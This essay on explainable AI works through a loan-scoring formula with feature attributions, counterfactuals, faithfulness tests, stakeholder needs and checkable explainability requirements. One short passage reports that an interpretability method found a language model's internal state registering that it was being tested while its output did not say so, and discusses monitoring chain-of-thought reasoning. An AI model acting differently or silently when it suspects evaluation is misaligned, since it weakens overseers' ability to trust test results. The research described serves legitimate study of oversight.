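# What explanations of AI systems are for: responsibility, maintainability, trustworthiness and fairness

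## How AI systems are explained, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into making AI systems understandable to people. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, after courts, hospitals and lenders had started to rely on machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from past data. An explanation of such a system might be a formula short enough to read, a list of the factors that most influenced one decision, or, for a chatbot, a passage of text about what went on inside the model. People usually want an explanation in order to do something, such as contest a refusal or repair a fault, so an explanation that serves one person well can be useless to another.

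### Why some systems are opaque

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons a system can be opaque, or a "black box": deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical expertise among the people examining it, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

COMPAS, a program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is opaque because its proprietary formula is secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that three simple rules about age and number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well, so the formula may not need to be complicated. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are opaque because they are so complex. Anthropic, a company that builds them, writes on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*,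 that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

The remedy depends on the cause. A company can end secrecy by publishing its model, and an expert can make up for a reader's lack of training. Neither step helps much with complexity, because an expert reading a model's billions of numbers would understand little more than anyone else. Most XAI methods are meant to address complexity.

### A loan model that anyone can read

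Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the following formula and lends to those who reach 50:

Score = 40 + 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt − 10 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode

Income is in hundreds of euros a month and debt is a percentage of income. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has debt of 10% and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 40 + 18 − 8 − 10 = 40, and the bank refuses her.

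This is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives linear regression, which includes the loan formula, as the typical example, since a person can run the calculation by hand and say what each part does. Size matters as much as form, because nobody could hold a linear formula with 300 terms in mind. Rudin doubts that any single definition of interpretability will cover all fields, but treats sparsity as a useful measure for data in tables, reasoning that people can handle only about seven things at once.

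Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables, and cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and because the team could read the results, it found errors in the data and made better predictions. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, are less sure, and list a possible loss of predictive power among the drawbacks. Rudin's argument looks strong for loan and bail decisions but applies less to language models, since no one has a readable formula that does the same work.

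When nobody can read a model, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. Local post-hoc methods explain a single output, while global ones try to characterise the whole model. Many post-hoc methods only require access to the model's inputs and outputs. The two most familiar local types are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, and the loan formula is simple enough to work both out by hand.

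### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for its contribution to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess for an applicant when nothing is known about her. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because these changes can depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

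Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one set of numbers meets three conditions. The numbers must sum exactly to the prediction, a missing input must receive zero, and an input's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. For a linear model with independent inputs, the whole procedure shrinks to one line:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

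If the average applicant at this bank has an income of 35 and debt of 15, and 20% of applicants live in listed postcodes, the average score is 40 + 21 − 12 − 2 = 47.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (hundreds of euros a month) | 0.6 | 30 | 35 | −3 |
| Debt (% of income) | −0.8 | 10 | 15 | +4 |
| Listed postcode (1 = yes) | −10 | 1 | 0.2 | −8 |

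The attributions sum to −7, which is the distance from the average score of 47 to her 40. The postcode did the most damage.

Debt takes 8 points off her score, yet its attribution is positive because she owes less than the average applicant. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes a feature's weight, which is a fixed property of the model, from its attribution, which is relative to a reference population. If the bank compared her only with other applicants from listed postcodes, her postcode attribution would be −10 × (1 − 1) = 0, with no change to the model or to her. Readers therefore need to know the comparison group to interpret an attribution such as −8.

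This division of the 7 points also depends on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If people in listed postcodes earn less on average, then learning her postcode changes the best guess about her income, and SHAP as originally defined would divide the points differently.

### Counterfactual explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score resulted from certain input values, and that certain other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. The definition doesn't refer to the inside of the model, so they think a company could give such explanations without disclosing how its system works.

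The refused applicant is 10 points short, and at least two counterfactuals are true of her:

- With the same income and debt but an unlisted postcode, she would have scored 50 and received the loan.
- With the same debt percentage and postcode but an income of about 4,667 euros a month, she would also have scored 50 (10 ÷ 0.6 is 16.67, or 1,667 euros more than she earns).

No counterfactual changes debt alone, since paying off everything would bring her only to 48. Whether moving house or earning 1,667 euros more is the smaller change depends on how one weighs them, and the mathematics doesn't determine the weights. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen according to what the person can change.

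The assumption of "everything else being constant" can also be unrealistic. She would need 4,667 euros only if her debt stayed at 10% of her income. If she owed the same amount in euros while her pay rose, that percentage would fall, and about 4,270 euros would be enough.

The postcode's effect is 10 points in the counterfactual and 8 in the attribution. Both figures are right, because the counterfactual compares the applicant with someone in an unlisted postcode, while the attribution compares her with an average in which a fifth of applicants live in listed postcodes.

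### Faithfulness

Suppose the loan officer tells the applicant that her debts were too high. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The officer's explanation is plausible, because banks do refuse people for high debt, but it is unfaithful, because her debt is below average and clearing it would not have got her the loan. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind where the law is involved, as when a judge takes the explanation of a rearrest prediction for the model's real reasoning.

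Anyone can catch the officer's mistake when the loan formula is in plain view, but catching such a mistake is much harder with a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge by looking whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who see an explanation are not good evidence that it is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-reading system whose explanations highlight random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system works.

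Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. In an erasure test, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. The result can depend on what replaces those inputs. In the loan model, replacing the applicant's postcode with an unlisted one raises her score to 50, which is enough for approval. If the average value of 0.2 is used instead, her score rises only to 48, so the refusal stands and the same attribution seems to fail the test.

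Another common measure, fidelity, is used when the explanation is itself a small model. It measures how often the small model gives the same output as the original. A small model with high fidelity can still misrepresent how the original works. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanatory model that used race could reproduce most of those predictions, even though the original does not use race.

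Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary, and that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations are approximations, but want to grade their faithfulness by task or by region of the inputs and ask when it is sufficient for practical use. The graded view seems more workable, but it helps a refused applicant only if someone has established that explanations are faithful for cases like hers. An average agreement of 90% does not show whether the explanation is right in her case. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against exempting "inherently interpretable" models from testing, because the claim that they are interpretable needs to be tested too.

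### Explanations of language models

Attributions and counterfactuals suit models with a few named inputs. A language model takes in thousands of words and produces text, so researchers have turned to two other sources of explanation.

One source of explanations is the model's internals. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units ("neurons") that pass numbers to one another, and an explanation from the internals describes what those numbers represent and do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn its internal numbers into a written description and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the reconstructed numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Applied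 to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked such findings with independent methods.

It is unclear how far this approach will go. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that single neurons, which most researchers had considered too tangled to study directly, are predictable and can be described concisely. This is encouraging, but describing a neuron is still far from explaining a model's answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its older aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and toward work that can help with safety within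 6 to 18 months.

The other source is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which many language models produce before an answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can be part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to working memory. A model can do only so many steps in a row internally, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, where people can read it. Models can solve short problems without writing out their reasoning, and the limit on what they can solve this way is rising. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

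### Who asks, and what they ask

Langer and colleagues sort a system's stakeholders into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. "User" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The user of the loan model is the loan officer, who works with the score, and the applicant is an affected party. The deployer is whoever at the bank decided to adopt the model. One person can belong to several classes.

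All of them may look at the same refusal but have different questions about it. The applicant probably wants to know what would get her the loan, or whether she has grounds to object. The counterfactuals address that fairly directly.

The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the score. It helps to see that the postcode accounts for most of the shortfall, and what the formula leaves out, such as a better-paid job that starts next month. Rudin considers it a serious weakness of black boxes that they hide what they leave out. For example, COMPAS ignores the severity of the current crime, and judges, who are supposed to weigh it themselves, may not know it is missing.

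The developer wants to know whether the 10-point deduction belongs in the model at all, or whether the bank could predict repayment just as well without it. The developer can't learn this from any explanation of this one refusal. It takes repayment records and a second model without the deduction for comparison.

A regulator is likely to care more about whom the whole list of postcodes affects, and whether the list is a proxy for ethnicity, than about this applicant. Langer and colleagues expect regulators to need global explanations to answer such questions, and affected parties to need local ones.

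Roles are a rough guide to what people need. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that roles conflate what a person knows with what that person wants. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnosis but need very different explanations, while an outside auditor may want as much detail as a developer but lack the developer's training. They propose describing what people know separately from what they want, and including knowledge from lived experience, such as things the applicant may know about her neighbourhood that nobody at the bank does.

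In practice, explanations served developers best, at least in the field's early years. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and engineers were the most common audience. They mainly used explanations to check their own models before release. Some loan officers also received attributions, but the people the models made decisions about rarely received any explanation. No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, which is the type needed to answer the regulator's question.

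## Why understanding is usually a means to another end

Langer and colleagues use the term "desideratum" (plural "desiderata") for something a stakeholder wants from a system, such as fairness or safety. "Goal" means the same thing here. They also propose a model of how an explanation helps someone reach a goal. The model is useful mainly because it separates the points at which an explanation can fail.

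### From explanation to goal

In this model, the process starts when a stakeholder has an unmet goal. An explainability approach, meaning any method or procedure for making a system easier to understand, provides information. This information helps the stakeholder understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the goal is met. If the goal remains unmet, some part of the process may need to change.

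For the refused applicant, the approach could be a search for counterfactuals, and the information could be that an unlisted postcode would have got her the loan. If she understands this, she may be able to contest the refusal. Approaches can also include people. Regulators often don't operate a system themselves, so a developer may have to study it and report to them. The developer must then understand the system before the regulator can, so the developer's complete chain is part of the first step in the regulator's chain.

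Whether information leads to understanding depends on who receives it and why they want it. Technical detail that helps an expert developer can confuse a novice. Someone looking for bias will read a table of attributions differently from someone who wants to improve accuracy, and may reach a different understanding.

Context can strengthen or weaken the later links. A loan officer with two minutes per application will get less from an explanation than one with an hour. Langer and colleagues also expect people to need more understanding when more is at stake. They cite Kizilcec's finding that explanations changed people's views of a system's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. For example, an applicant who gets the loan she expected may not care how the formula treats postcodes.

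Langer and colleagues searched the literature and found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that presented XAI as a way to satisfy some desideratum. They listed 29 desiderata, from acceptance to verification, and the most publications cited trust. Most of the publications only asserted the benefit. A minority tested it, with results ranging from positive to mixed to inconclusive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a similar mismatch, in which researchers optimise their methods for narrow technical objectives but claim broad and often underspecified uses for them. The links in the model's chain are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

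Speith, Speith and colleagues (2023) apply the model to microchips in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*. They call all desiderata "downstream" goals because they follow from understanding. The evidence does not show that this holds for all desiderata, and some of the objections below concern this point.

### Having a fair system and knowing that it is fair

Langer and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a goal such as fairness can be satisfied. Fairness is substantially satisfied if the system is sufficiently fair, and epistemically satisfied for a stakeholder who can tell whether, and how far, the system is fair. If a regulator discovers that the bank's postcode list discriminates, fairness is epistemically satisfied for her but not substantially satisfied.

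For some goals, the two kinds of satisfaction are highly correlated, and Langer and colleagues use autonomy as their example. Suppose the loan officer wants to keep making her own decisions with the system's help. An explanation shows her that the formula ignores an applicant's better-paid job that starts next month. She can now tell how much room the score leaves for her own judgement, and the same knowledge lets her decide more independently. The match is still imperfect, because no explanation will give her autonomy if the bank forbids her to overrule the score.

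Other goals require more than understanding the system. A regulator may want a system to comply with ethical principles. A good explanation can help her find out whether it does, but it doesn't make the system more ethical. Someone has to act on what she has learned, for example by removing the postcode deduction. The explanation contributes to substantial satisfaction only indirectly, by showing people what to repair.

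Langer and colleagues claim that explanations can contribute to the epistemic satisfaction of every desideratum. This is plausible as long as even a small contribution counts. A regulator checking whether the bank refuses one ethnic group more often than another would probably learn more from a table of past decisions than from any number of explanations of individual refusals.

### What it means to understand a system

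Understanding is the link between an explanation and the end it serves, and it is the hardest of the three to define. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanation methods have no well-defined goal without an account of what it means to understand a model or a decision. Two accounts of understanding are common in this literature.

On one account, understanding a system means having an accurate mental model of it, an internal picture that lets a person describe the system, explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Researchers can ask people to think aloud about how the system works, or to draw it, and then compare the result with the real system. Langer and colleagues suggest looking for gaps, misconceptions and overconfidence. For instance, a loan officer might draw a box for "character" that isn't in the system's formula.

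*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second account of understanding, based on what a person can do, and distinguishes six clusters of abilities. The table applies each cluster to the loan model and gives a way to measure it.

| Ability | In the loan example | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Reading "40" as a score below the cut-off of 50 | Most studies presuppose it and recruit or prepare participants accordingly |
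| Assessing | Judging whether the postcode deduction is acceptable | People choose between equally accurate models that work in different ways |
| Predicting | Estimating whether the next applicant will reach 50 | People state what the model will output for new cases |
| Intervening | Finding a change that leads to approval, or altering the formula | People say which inputs to change, or improve the model themselves |
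| Explaining | Telling the applicant how her inputs produced the score | People identify why a model fails |
| Designing | Building a formula that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness | Speith and colleagues knew of no experiments; developers can check a finished model against its requirements |

The abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, although intervening and explaining are on the same level. Someone may have a demanding ability without an easier one. For example, a programmer can explain how the formula produced a score of 40 but be unable to assess whether 40 was reasonable, because judging that takes knowledge of lending.

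This account is attractive because it connects understanding to goals. Speith and colleagues imagine a hiring system that rejects an applicant, April. To find out whether it treated her unfairly, she has to be able to assess what led to the rejection. To find out whether the system is fair overall, an outside auditor, Sam, has to assess statistics about its behaviour and predict that it will go on behaving that way. A developer who has to correct an unfair system needs to be able to intervene. All three care about fairness, but an explanation that helps April could be useless to Sam.

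Equating understanding with abilities raises two worries. Someone may understand a system but lack the words to explain it, or may repeat an explanation without grasping it. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities don't capture the whole concept, but say they are offering an account useful for XAI, not a definition. They treat parroting and lucky guesses as measurement problems, which a researcher can address by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict a range of hypothetical cases. They reject self-reports as a measure because people may feel they understand a system without being able to do anything with it. Psychologists have found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects.

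The two accounts overlap in practice, because researchers often test mental models by asking for predictions. They differ when a person's mental model is wrong but still good enough for the task. A loan officer might believe that the system uses local crime rates, when it only has a list of postcodes, and still predict nearly every refusal. She has one of the six abilities despite her wrong mental model. That may be enough if she only needs to warn applicants of a likely refusal, but she would need a more accurate mental model to defend the refusal to an ombudsman. The abilities account handles both cases more easily, because it requires researchers to specify what the person has to be able to do.

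### The argument and its premises

The case for treating explanations as means can be put in three lines:

1. People demand explanations of AI systems because some goal of theirs is unmet.
2. Explanations serve such goals by helping people understand the system.
3. So people should judge explanations by how well they serve those goals.

The first premise fits the observation that people ask for more information after an unfavourable outcome. The literature review is weaker support than it seems, because it records what researchers said stakeholders want. Where the publications named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to supply one. The premise may also be true by definition. The 29 desiderata include transparency and scientific insight, and if understanding itself counts as a goal, then anyone who wants to understand has an unmet goal. The premise is informative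 only if the goals can be described without mentioning understanding. Most of the desiderata, including safety, accuracy and privacy, can be described this way, but some cannot.

The second premise has exceptions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that reads text and highlights random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights would improve people's decisions without teaching them anything about how the system works. Defenders of the premise could reply that users have gained the ability to assess the system's answers, which counts as understanding on the abilities account. Someone who equates understanding with an accurate mental model can't give that reply.

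Explanations that reassure people without informing them are a more troubling exception. If a bank wants applicants to accept refusals without complaint, a soothing but uninformative letter might work well. Speith and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to create a false sense of understanding when their interests conflict with those of the people receiving the explanation. They consider it ethically preferable for explanations to increase trust only by helping people assess whether a system deserves it. This turns the second premise into a norm that explanations ought to work through understanding, even though they can work without it.

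The conclusion also needs a further step, because the premises describe what people want and how explanations work, while the conclusion tells people how to judge. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, takes the missing step from means-end epistemology. This is a theory on which someone with a given epistemic end, such as holding only true beliefs, ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. On this account, XAI seeks to provide

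> instruments that produce explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s* to achieve goal *g*.

The topic is the aspect of the system that needs explaining. Buchholz compares two systems that produce plain English explanations for users. One identifies a bird as a Western Grebe and mentions its long white neck. The other controls a car and reports that it is driving on because its lane is clear. The explanations look alike, but the first describes features of the picture that fit the answer, while the second draws on the parts of the scene that the driving system's internal attention focused on. Someone who wants to know what goes on inside a system should choose the second method. The same person can also ask about different topics at different times, so knowing the stakeholder is not enough to choose an explanation.

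Buchholz recommends starting with the goal, then deciding what explanation would serve it, and only then choosing a method. A method that suits one goal may not suit another. Buchholz judges counterfactual explanations suitable for identifying and contesting a bad decision, but unsuitable for telling people how to get a better one, because they don't account for cause and effect in the world. The applicant's target of 4,667 euros a month, for example, may be higher than she needs.

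Buchholz complains that European data protection law and the AI Act, then still a draft, required transparency without specifying its purpose precisely. The criticism is fair, because nobody can test whether an explanation is good enough without knowing what it is for.

However, the principle is too strong if taken literally. Several methods may further the same end, and the principle gives no way to rank them or to weigh one person's end against another's. Langer and colleagues give the example of a personnel selection test, where a full explanation might help one applicant understand her low score but allow the next to game the test. It seems safer to conclude that an explanation suits an end if it furthers that end, and to leave open whether anyone ought to provide it.

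### Reaching the goal without understanding

If an explanation is a means to another end, something else may serve that end better. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. People who complain about black boxes often want something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and the best way to get it may not involve interpreting the algorithm. In her view, researchers who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem and are likely to overlook other solutions.

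In the loan model, for example, the regulator can find out whether the postcode deduction harms an ethnic group by comparing refusal rates with and without it. The comparison would work just as well if the formula were a black box that took the postcode as an input, and nobody would have to understand the rest.

Doctors often use treatments successfully without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. If good evidence of results matters more than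 a plausible explanation, a hospital should test a diagnostic system on the exact task it will perform and compare it with current practice. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would mean missed diagnoses.

A well-known case seems to suggest that understanding is an end in itself. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than the general population. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Using the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered them, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

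Explanations can be valuable as a source of things to test, even where testing decides whether a model is fit for use. The network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could be used to answer. The mistake would have been to use it for a different question. Defenders of black boxes can rightly say that careful validation for the intended use should catch this, but somebody has to suspect that the questions differ before testing for it, and a readable model makes such suspicions more likely.

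Others defend explanations in medicine on practical grounds. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build them, since a system helps no patients if doctors refuse to use it. But if doctors prefer interpretable systems only because they overrate them, it might be better to change the doctors' minds. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more directly that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Researchers can measure whether they do so in a given hospital.

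In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem only insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on, or to get good decisions from clinicians and machines together. On this view, explanations have to be weighed against other remedies, such as evidence that the system is reliable. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability.

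In a reply to Krishnan that applies beyond medicine, Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. People can describe what they want to buy without mentioning money, but they still have reason to earn it. The comparison is helpful, but money buys almost anything, while a given piece of understanding has narrower uses. Knowing that the postcode lowered the score by 10 points helps an applicant to object, but it doesn't help a developer predict whether the formula will still work next year. On the abilities account, different goals often call for different kinds of understanding.

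Speith and colleagues reply that the same abilities recur across many goals, so it is efficient to study them separately. They add that people may need to know that a system is fair even after engineers have made it fair, which is an epistemic matter. The second point is right, but that knowledge might come from an audit rather than an explanation. Neither reply shows that understanding is necessary in general, so Krishnan's advice to start from the end goal still holds, and it agrees with the conclusion of the means-end argument.

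### Understanding for its own sake

Even in science, the most natural place to look for understanding that needs no further purpose, understanding a model is usually a means to another end. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists usually want to understand some phenomenon, such as a disease, and use the model to do so. Understanding the disease may be valuable in itself, but understanding the model is still a means. The textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* does list discovering insights as a goal of its own, alongside improving a model and justifying it.

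Understanding an AI system may not even be a necessary means to another end. Beisbart and Räz discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that the main obstacle to learning from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about how the model relates to what it represents. A scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how the code does it. Similarly, Sullivan argues, scientists with limited knowledge of a neural network that recognises melanoma can still use it to understand melanoma better, if they know how the network's patterns relate to the disease.

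The situation is different when the AI system is itself the object of study. Researchers may find it worth knowing for its own sake what a language model's neurons do, as biologists do with cells. This matters for how such research gets funded and judged. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on an online forum, objects to measuring interpretability research by its immediate effect on safety tasks. It argues that interpretability work has to compete with black-box methods that don't have its extra overhead, so the research that survives is whatever did well on the measure, whether or not it led to understanding.

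The objection is a good argument against short deadlines, but it doesn't refute the means-end argument. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that people need to understand how trained systems work as a whole to achieve goals such as safety, and that studying them piece by piece doesn't provide this understanding. If they are right, ambitious research is also a means to such goals, but a slow one, and a test after six months could fail to show its value.

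Respect for persons is a harder case, because one may think that a bank owes the refused applicant its reasons even if she can't change the outcome and doesn't want to appeal. Beisbart and Räz note that a right to explanation arguably concerns the reasons that justify a decision, which doesn't require a full account of how the system works. Some defences of this right are instrumental, such as Vredenburgh's, which rests on people's need to pursue their goals and hold decision-makers to account. But someone who thinks the reasons are owed regardless of their use should reject the claim that understanding is only ever a means to other desiderata. On this view, the explanation succeeds once the applicant understands the true reasons, whatever she does with them.

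### When understanding leaves the goal unmet

Understanding can also work against a goal. Someone who knows little about a system may trust it too much, and trust it less after learning when it fails. Langer and colleagues say that the desideratum of trusting the system is then better satisfied epistemically but worse satisfied substantially. The loss of trust is surely an improvement if the earlier trust was misplaced. They also report an experiment by Langer on automated personnel selection, in which extra information made the system seem more transparent but lowered its acceptance. A regulator might consider that explanation a success even if the company using the system considers it a failure.

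This is all consistent with the second premise, which doesn't require understanding to be sufficient, but it is a problem for the conclusion. Suppose a regulator correctly understands that the postcode list is discriminatory but has no legal power to change it. If we judge the explanation only by whether the system became fair, the explanation failed, even though nothing was wrong with it.

Langer and colleagues therefore suggest checking understanding separately when a goal remains unmet. If the regulator hasn't understood the system, she may need different information or a different method. If she has understood it and the system is still unfair, better explanations are unlikely to help, and the remedy has to be something else, such as redesigning the system or, in this case, changing the law. An explanation should therefore be judged first by whether it produces the understanding that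 the goal requires.

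## Turning a goal into a requirement that can be checked

Engineers write requirements that state what a system must do and how well, then check the finished system against them. An explanation can be checked the same way if someone first writes down what it is for and how to tell whether it worked, but doing so has proved difficult.

### How engineers specify a quality

A functional requirement describes something the system does, such as calculating a score from income, debt and postcode. A tester can check it by entering an application and comparing the result with the expected score. A non-functional requirement describes an attribute of the system or a constraint on it, such as being secure. The tester needs to know what counts as secure before checking it.

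The usual method is to refine the desired quality step by step. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, give the example of a company that wants more security. It narrows this goal to a more secure login, then to a login with two separate proofs of identity, and finally to functions that programmers can build. The company also chooses a measure to show whether each solution meets the requirement. But the login may pass all its tests while intruders get in some other way, so the company still needs to check the original goal.

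Most researchers treat explainability as a non-functional requirement. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) argues that it should be classified as a functional one. The classification matters less than it may seem, because refining a quality far enough turns it into functions. For example, "The system lists the facts that the formula ignores" describes a function, even if the reason for building it is a quality.

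### A definition with blanks to fill in

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, observed that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. They wanted to make the demand precise enough for a standard certification process. They defined explainability relative to a target group, a context and an aspect of the system. A system is explainable in this sense if there is a way to produce an explanation that makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect in that context.

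Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, built on this. Slightly reworded, their definition is:

> A system *S* is explainable to an addressee *A*, with respect to an aspect *X* and in a context *C*, if and only if some explainer *E* can enable *A* to understand *X* in *C* by giving information *I*.

For the refused loan applicant, the system is the loan model and the aspect is why her score fell short. She is the addressee, and the context might be reading the refusal letter at home. The explainer could be the software that writes the letter, and the information could be the two counterfactuals.

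*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and straight back on because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer can find the reason in the message log, but the average driver would need a symbol on the map. Bohlender and Köhl refer to representative members of a group so that one driver who cannot read maps does not make the system unexplainable.

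The explainer can also be a person. A bank could make its model explainable to applicants by training its loan officers to explain it, so a requirement should state who or what does the explaining.

The definition omits a trigger and the goal. Bohlender and Köhl concede that, under their similar definition, a system could count as explainable even if nobody received the explanation when they asked for it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes the goal in its own definition, and proposes that an explanation must consist of provably correct information and measurably contribute to understanding.

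It is sensible to require measurability, but requiring provable correctness is too strict for many AI systems. Leue and colleagues have in mind systems that engineers build from explicit models, which they can use to derive a correct explanation. Nobody has such a model of the inner workings of a large neural network, so most post-hoc explanations of one would not count as explanations under that requirement. It seems better to make faithfulness a separate requirement with its own test.

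### Why "the system shall be explainable" cannot be tested

Suppose the bank puts this sentence into its contract with a software supplier. On delivery, the supplier shows the loan formula to a developer, who understands it immediately, and says the requirement has been met. The bank disagrees, because an applicant who saw the same formula had no idea what to do with it. No test can settle the dispute, since the contract doesn't say who has to understand what. Even if it did, the two sides could still disagree about whether it is enough for six out of ten loan officers to understand.

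Practitioners run into the same difficulty. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck to collect, write and check explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature while thinking aloud. The participants disagreed about what an explanation is. When brainstorming, they drifted towards more familiar properties, such as performance and safety. When writing the requirements, they were unsure how to make them measurable, and when checking them, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone. These are preliminary results from one company, but the participants knew the feature and used established methods, so practitioners elsewhere probably have similar trouble.

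### Two requirements for one loan model

The table fills in the blanks for the loan officer and for the developer. The numbers are invented, and a real bank would have to choose its own.

| | Loan officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Appropriate reliance: following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | Maintainability: finding and repairing faults quickly |
| Aspect | Which facts in the applicant's file the formula ignores | How each part of the formula affects the score |
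| Context | Before confirming a refusal, with two minutes per file | After a fault report, with 30 minutes and access to past scores |
| Information | A list of the ignored facts | The points each input adds or takes away, for one applicant and on average |
| Measure | Officers name the relevant ignored fact in ten test files | Developers locate ten faults that testers have planted in copies of the model |
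| Pass mark | Nine officers out of ten succeed on at least eight files | Each developer locates at least eight faults |

The first requirement is that before a loan officer confirms a refusal, the system must list the facts in the applicant's file that did not affect the score. With two minutes per file, at least nine of ten officers must name the relevant ignored fact in at least eight of ten test files. The supplier and the bank should be able to agree on whether the system meets this requirement, even if they disagree about whether it is the right one.

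A pass mark means little if people can reach it by guessing. If the officers only had to say whether the formula had ignored something relevant, an officer who tossed a coin for each file would get eight or more right about once in 18 attempts. Asking them to name the ignored fact makes it much harder to pass by luck.

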